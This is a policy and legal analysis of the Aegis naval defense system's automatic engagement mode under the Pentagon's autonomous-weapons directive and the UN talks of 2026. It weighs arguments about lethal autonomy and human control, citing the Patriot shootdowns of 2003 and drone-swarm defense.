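The directive does not name Aegis or any other weapon. Pentagon officials have said little about how they apply it to particular systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The case for placing Aegis under the exemption therefore rests on the directive's wording and on Scharre's notes on the 2023 text, which mention Aegis twice.

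He cites Aegis and the Army's Patriot as weapons with several modes, and comments that a weapon with an autonomous mode "must be reviewed". He is discussing a separate exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, which a weapon loses if it has any mode meant to work autonomously. Aegis therefore cannot use that exemption, even if its crews never activate Auto-Special. It can still be exempt from the senior officials' review, but it has to qualify as a supervised defensive weapon. His other remark, about putting Aegis on an uncrewed vessel, treats it as one.

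A captain's advance approval of a doctrine statement does not make automatic engagement semi-autonomous under the directive. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. The directive expressly excludes a general class of targets, which is what a doctrine statement describes.

Paragraph 1.2.d(2) sets five conditions for the exemption. The easiest for Aegis to meet is that the defended ship or other platform has people aboard, as every Navy cruiser, destroyer and carrier does.

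Auto-Special also counts as operator-supervised. The definition requires a design that lets operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon malfunctions, and the crew has the firing key and the abort button. But a crew can abort a mistaken shot only if something reveals the mistake before the missile hits, and nothing did aboard the Vincennes. The definition covers only what the design allows, so a weapon can meet it without any assurance that the crew will notice an error in time.

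The requirement of a materiel target is harder to apply. A missile is plainly materiel, and so is a crewed aircraft if the word means equipment, but destroying the aircraft will probably kill the people inside. The directive leaves the meaning of "materiel" to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. Scharre reads the word as equipment, not people, and includes aircraft and vehicles among the permitted targets. He says the rule is the same in substance as in 2012, when the text barred "selecting humans as targets". On this view, a weapon that picks out an approaching bomber is selecting equipment, even with a crew aboard, whereas soldiers on foot would be human targets.

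Scharre's reading of the policy is the stronger one, because both versions restrict what the weapon selects and neither requires the target to be unoccupied. A critic could reply that the distinction makes little moral difference to the bomber's crew. Scharre's reading does not make an airliner a permitted target. If a ship's crew did not intend to attack one, the directive classes the shot as an "unintended engagement", and the general rules require designers to make such engagements less likely.

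Whether Aegis is engaged in local defense depends on what it is protecting. A destroyer shooting at a missile aimed at itself is clearly engaged in local defense. But the Navy built Aegis to protect carriers, which may be many kilometers from their escorts. The 2012 phrase "onboard defense" fits that job poorly, unless "onboard" describes where the weapon is rather than what it defends. The 2023 addition of networked defense largely solves the problem, because the exemption now covers one ship defending another.

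The word "local" still limits the exemption somewhat, but the directive does not define it. The exemption clearly covers shooting down missiles as they close on a carrier group. It probably would not cover an automatic shot at a bomber hundreds of kilometers away that had not yet attacked. Using a ship to defend a city against ballistic missiles raises a different problem, because a city is neither a platform nor, in the usual military sense, an installation.

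The attack must also be either time-critical or a saturation attack. A supersonic missile that appears on the horizon is clearly time-critical, but a drone flying at 50 m/s would need more than eight minutes to cover the same 25 km. Firing automatically at one such drone is hard to justify under the exemption, though a swarm could count as a saturation attack. Crews can respect this distinction by writing speed and distance limits into a rule, or by keeping a package of rules for massed attacks.

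Auto-Special therefore fits the exemption well when a crew uses it against missiles attacking its own ship or group. It fits less well against slower or more distant targets.

### Upgrades, commanders and waivers

The exemption depends on how the Navy intends to use the weapon, so an upgrade can take a system outside it. Under paragraph 4.1.b, a modified version of a weapon that never went through the senior review needs that review unless its intended use stays within an exemption. Aegis probably never went through it, since the first ships entered service decades before the review existed. New software that let Auto-Special react faster to cruise missiles would not need the review, but software that let a ship attack missile launchers on shore by itself would. Both upgrades would need testing and a legal review.

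Paragraph 2.12.c also makes the combatant commanders, who run US forces in each region, responsible for seeing that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. A commander in the Middle East could not tell destroyers to use Auto-Special for offensive strikes without that approval, even if the software allowed it.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review under paragraph 4.2. Under the 2012 version of this rule, a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 version omits that limit, but the service must still have a legal review done, because the waiver covers only the senior review and its checklist, and another part of the directive requires the legal review separately. A waiver could therefore remove only the senior officials' check that the legal review had been done.

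Congress has since required the Pentagon to disclose waivers of the directive. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, gives the defense secretary 30 days to notify the congressional defense committees in writing. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The law also covers any successor to the directive.

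A weapon that qualifies for an exemption needs no waiver, so this law would not require notice to lawmakers about Auto-Special. Lawmakers do get annual reports on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, which DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) describes. The fiscal 2026 law requires those reports to cover legal reviews as well.

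### Criticism and the 2026 order to rewrite the directive

Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revised directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes for these weapons, but called it "an inadequate response" to their ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. The former official in War on the Rocks worries, by contrast, that myths about the policy discourage the military from developing autonomy that the rules allow.

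Both complaints have some force. The directive sets real requirements, but it is an internal policy that the Pentagon can partly waive and must rewrite if a president orders it to. President Donald Trump ordered an update on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to issue it and required a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer unnecessary barriers, but also for reliable, controllable systems. It does not mention the exemption for defensive weapons.

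Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later to warn against a hasty revision. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new text shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force. Coons and Reed (2026) introduced a Senate bill that June to set legal requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them.

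As of December 5, 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no sign that the Pentagon had published an updated directive. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on December 2, describes plans for a new command for drones and robotic weapons but does not mention a revised directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a text that it has not released. Congress might know which, because a 2023 law requires the defense secretary to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change (DefenseScoop, *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps*, 2023).

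The 2023 exemption is the latest on public record, and its future is unknown. A quicker senior review would make little difference to Aegis, which probably does not go through one. Changes to the general rules on testing and controls, or to the definitions of local defense or an operator-supervised weapon, would affect Aegis directly.

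## How Aegis is used in arguments about lethal autonomy

Almost nobody in the debate over autonomous weapons denies that Aegis can fire by itself, but people disagree about what this implies. Some American officials and analysts infer that autonomy is old, lawful and manageable, so a broad ban would be a mistake. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many campaigners think rules can permit ship defenses while forbidding other weapons. The academics Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts see air defense as a warning, because they think it has led armed forces to accept very little human control.

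### Long use as an argument against a ban

Work gives one of the fullest versions of the argument from long use. His history begins in May 1943 with Fido, an air-dropped torpedo that listened for German submarines and steered itself toward them, and continues through homing missiles and submarine-hunting mines to Aegis and Patriot. He concludes that eight decades of combat show that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can make force more discriminating. As evidence of human error, he cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and that people made most of those mistakes.

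The United States has made similar arguments at the United Nations, where states have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In a 2018 working paper, it said that autonomy in weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and it has long held that existing law is sufficient. A treaty that banned every weapon able to select and engage targets without further human action would cover Auto-Special, so ships would have to defend against saturation attacks in slower modes.

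The Aegis precedent is a good answer to the claim that autonomy in weapons is unlawful in itself, but few of the leading advocates of a treaty want a ban on all autonomy in weapons. The precedent is weaker as evidence of safety, because Aegis crews have mostly kept automatic firing switched off.

### Ship defenses as a permitted case

Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012), but put automatic defenses in a separate class. These included Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles close to a ship. Such systems seemed less dangerous to civilians, Human Rights Watch wrote, because they are stationary, defensive, and aimed at munitions. It also doubted that the people supervising them had enough time to do so, and wanted further study. It has since backed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or lack meaningful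 human control, and regulate other autonomous weapons.

The ICRC proposes a similar limit. Its working paper for the UN talks of August 2026, described in ICRC (2026), recommends banning autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and restricting others to "military objectives by nature". An anti-ship missile is a military objective by nature, whereas a civilian truck carrying ammunition becomes a lawful target only through its use. Aegis would easily meet this restriction when used against missiles and warplanes, but less easily when used against a speedboat or a hobby drone that someone has armed.

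Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) object to a single standard of control for every autonomous weapon, from one that attacks targets of opportunity in a town to one that stops incoming rockets. They argue that milder control may be enough for some defensive systems and for weapons in very limited surroundings. They are equally critical of a Dutch approach that, as they read it, leaves a weapon unrestrained once deployed.

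"Defensive" and "bounded" describe how a crew uses Aegis. The same ship can also fire at crewed aircraft near a civil air route, so exempting Aegis as a type of equipment would permit too much. Supporters of regulation can answer that the rules should govern how a weapon is used, with limits on targets, area and time. The recent UN drafts take roughly that approach.

### How the UN text treats such defenses

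On September 4, 2026, the CCW's expert group adopted a report setting out possible elements of an agreement. Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target without operator intervention "in a way that results in loss of life". The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes and analyzes the passage in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

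Shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. This matters for missile defenses because the phrase about loss of life might seem to exclude them. States argued about the phrase for days. South Korea proposed adding a reference to lethal force to the main definition, and Panama replied that the law of war also protects people from injury and protects civilian objects, as a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records.

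On that reading, Aegis very probably falls within paragraph 25, because it can destroy a crewed aircraft even if its active rules cover only missiles. Like the Pentagon's directive, the UN text makes an exception for a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen. The chair said that a general class of targets does not qualify, so doctrine statements do not meet this exception either.

The draft text does not ban every system it covers. Switzerland described it as having two tiers, with some systems prohibited and others regulated. The Swiss delegate called the draft a minimum basis for moving forward, according to the United Nations transcript for September 3.

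The clearest example of the proposed regulation is GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft that negotiators later revised. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and should not let it significantly change its mission parameters. Aegis crews can meet most of this with tightly written rules and the firing key. The people responsible should also be able to adequately anticipate the weapon's effects, which is harder to achieve. Some of the operators Montgomery interviewed did not fully understand how their doctrine statements interacted.

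The draft left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so a later treaty could still exempt ship defenses by name. Turkey also stated for the record that, in its reading, the adopted text does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorized in advance, including for self-protection.

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement by the middle of the CCW's review conference in November 2026 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate one. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from both the United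 States and Russia.

### Air defense as a warning

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, accept that autonomy in weapons is old, but their conclusion is the opposite of Work's. They catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air defense systems from around the world, then examined how people and machines interacted in four systems involved in mistaken shootdowns: the Aegis on the USS Vincennes, the missile systems that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, and Patriot.

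Bode and Watts found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took over more tasks. The work left to people was "minimal but impossibly complex", since they had to catch the machine's rare mistakes very quickly. Bode and Watts call this control meaningless in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate properly about a particular target, and the idea of control has come to mean less over time. They argue that armed forces have thereby created, without public debate, an unspoken norm about how small a human role is acceptable.

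In their view, control is meaningful only if the operator understands how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, knows enough about the situation, can question the machine's choice, and has a way to abort. They want these conditions written into international law.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Critics of lethal autonomy find their strongest evidence in the Patriot missile system. On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad and that the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had probably failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which cut it off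 from the wider air picture. Its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

A day later, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned of a hostile radar fired at a Patriot battery but hurt no one. On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The computer had shown a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to *Army of None*, an officer told the battery to ready its launchers but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

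The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that the mix of air traffic had been unusual. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. Wrongly destroying two jets is a terrible result for a system that engaged nine missiles. Measured against all sorties, the error rate was about one in 20,000, although many of those flights never came near a battery.

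The Tornado case is especially useful to Bode and Watts because a person approved the shot but met none of the conditions they set. The crew did not know that the classification criteria were too loose, had a poor view of the situation and had little time to question the computer.

Bode and Watts's broader claim is less secure. They chose cases that ended in disaster, which can show how control fails but not how often. The Vincennes is a poor example, since its crew fired manually and disbelieved correct data. Aegis crews have also resisted automatic firing, the opposite of what one would expect under a norm of passive supervision. Bode and Watts could reply that the norm is visible in what crews treat as adequate supervision, even if they rarely use the automatic mode, and that the Gettysburg's crew trusted failing equipment in 2024 much as the Patriot crews had trusted theirs. That reply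 supports the view that passive supervision is dangerous, but it does not establish that every navy has accepted such supervision.

### From missiles at sea to targets on land

The precedent matters most if it can justify weapons that hunt people or vehicles on land. Those weapons would work in very different conditions.

| | Auto-Special against incoming missiles | A weapon hunting people or vehicles on land |
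|---|---|---|
| Target | An object whose speed and path usually give it away | A vehicle that may look civilian, or a person who may be a civilian or trying to surrender |
| Clutter | Waves, weather, coastlines and other aircraft | Buildings, trees, wrecks, decoys and traffic |
| Civilians | Often few, but airliners may be overhead | Often many, and hard to tell from fighters |
| Duration | Seconds per engagement, though rules can stay active for longer | Minutes or hours of searching |
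| Time to veto | A few seconds | Possibly longer, if an operator can see what the weapon sees |
| Switching off | A key on the ship, or a button to destroy the interceptor | A radio link that an enemy can jam, or a timer set before launch |

Land weapons may compare well with Aegis on some points. The operator of a drone circling over a road may have more time to object than a ship's crew facing a sea-skimming missile. But the operator can't use that time if the link to the drone fails, whereas the Aegis crew sits next to the controls.

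Clutter and civilians make the largest difference. Take a hypothetical computer that recognizes nearly every real target and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other objects. A ship using it against ten missiles, with 20 other aircraft nearby, would average about ten correct shots and 0.02 wrong ones. In an area with two missile launchers and 3,000 civilian vehicles, the same computer would flag the two launchers and about three civilian vehicles. Patriot had this problem in 2003, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

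The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that an attacker's legal duty to verify a target applies to each particular object, so approving a category in advance does not meet it. Mobile rocket launchers may all be lawful targets, but someone still has to establish that a sensor has found a launcher and not a civilian vehicle. Behavior provides much of that proof when a fast object is diving at a warship, but not when a vehicle is parked.

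The Pentagon's history supports this caution. After the 1991 Gulf War it developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon meant to find ballistic missile launchers that fired and then hid. According to Work, it could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but defense leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches. A data link would have let operators check targets, but it would have added cost and created new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. The Pentagon had by then operated Aegis for years, so its leaders evidently did not think that accepting Aegis settled whether to field LOCAAS.

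Defenders of autonomous land weapons can fairly reply that commanders can restrict those weapons too. A weapon that attacks only tanks, for 20 minutes, in a stretch of desert without civilians, has more in common with Auto-Special than with a machine hunting gunmen in a city. Work's figures on human misidentification also weaken the assumption that people would do better. But his figures concern people's errors, and Aegis provides no data on how a machine would perform in the same villages.

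### When attacks are too fast for people

The strongest reason for automatic defense is that a crew may have no alternative. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that at today's speeds there was "no other answer other than to leverage artificial intelligence" (quoted by Bode and Watts). An essay in War on the Rocks gives ship self-defense in autonomous mode as an example of a task that can work less well with a human in the loop than without one.

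Bode and Watts reply that faster aircraft and missiles have been shrinking the human role since the middle of the last century, and that if speed always justifies shrinking it further, the process will never stop. They are right about the trend, but this does not help a captain with 30 seconds left. A better response is to accept that automatic fire is sometimes necessary and permit it only then. If it is permissible because a missile will otherwise hit the ship, it is no longer permissible when the crew has time to decide, as it usually does with a single slow drone.

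The need for speed is rarely as strong a reason for automatic engagement on land as it is for Aegis. Some cases are close, such as a system that protects a tank from incoming rockets. But LOCAAS needed speed because its targets might escape, which is different from losing a ship with its crew. Supporters of faster autonomy would say that an escaped launcher can fire again and kill people. That danger is real, but it gives commanders a reason to find launchers sooner and protect their data links before they give up checking targets.

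### Drone swarms and targeting software

The number of incoming weapons may now strain defenders as much as their speed does. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande. When hundreds of drones arrive at once, even slow ones can require decisions faster than people can make them. That extends the argument for Auto-Special to slow targets, but these are easier than fast missiles to confuse with friendly aircraft coming in to land.

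Bondar and Mande mainly propose widening the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select and engage targets by commanding other weapons. Their reason is that people still tend to think of the drone or missile as the weapon. They do not cite Aegis, but it is a good precedent for their proposal because, in Auto-Special, the ship's computer chooses the target and the interceptor only chases it.

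The comparison is limited here too, because Aegis applies rules that its own crew wrote for its own surroundings, while the software Bondar and Mande describe would combine many kinds of data and direct forces over a whole battlefield. Sari sees a related problem in the UN definition. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third unit may fire, with the roles changing from one engagement to the next. It may then be impossible to say in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon and needs a legal review. This question also applies to Aegis ships, which already fire using data from sensors elsewhere.
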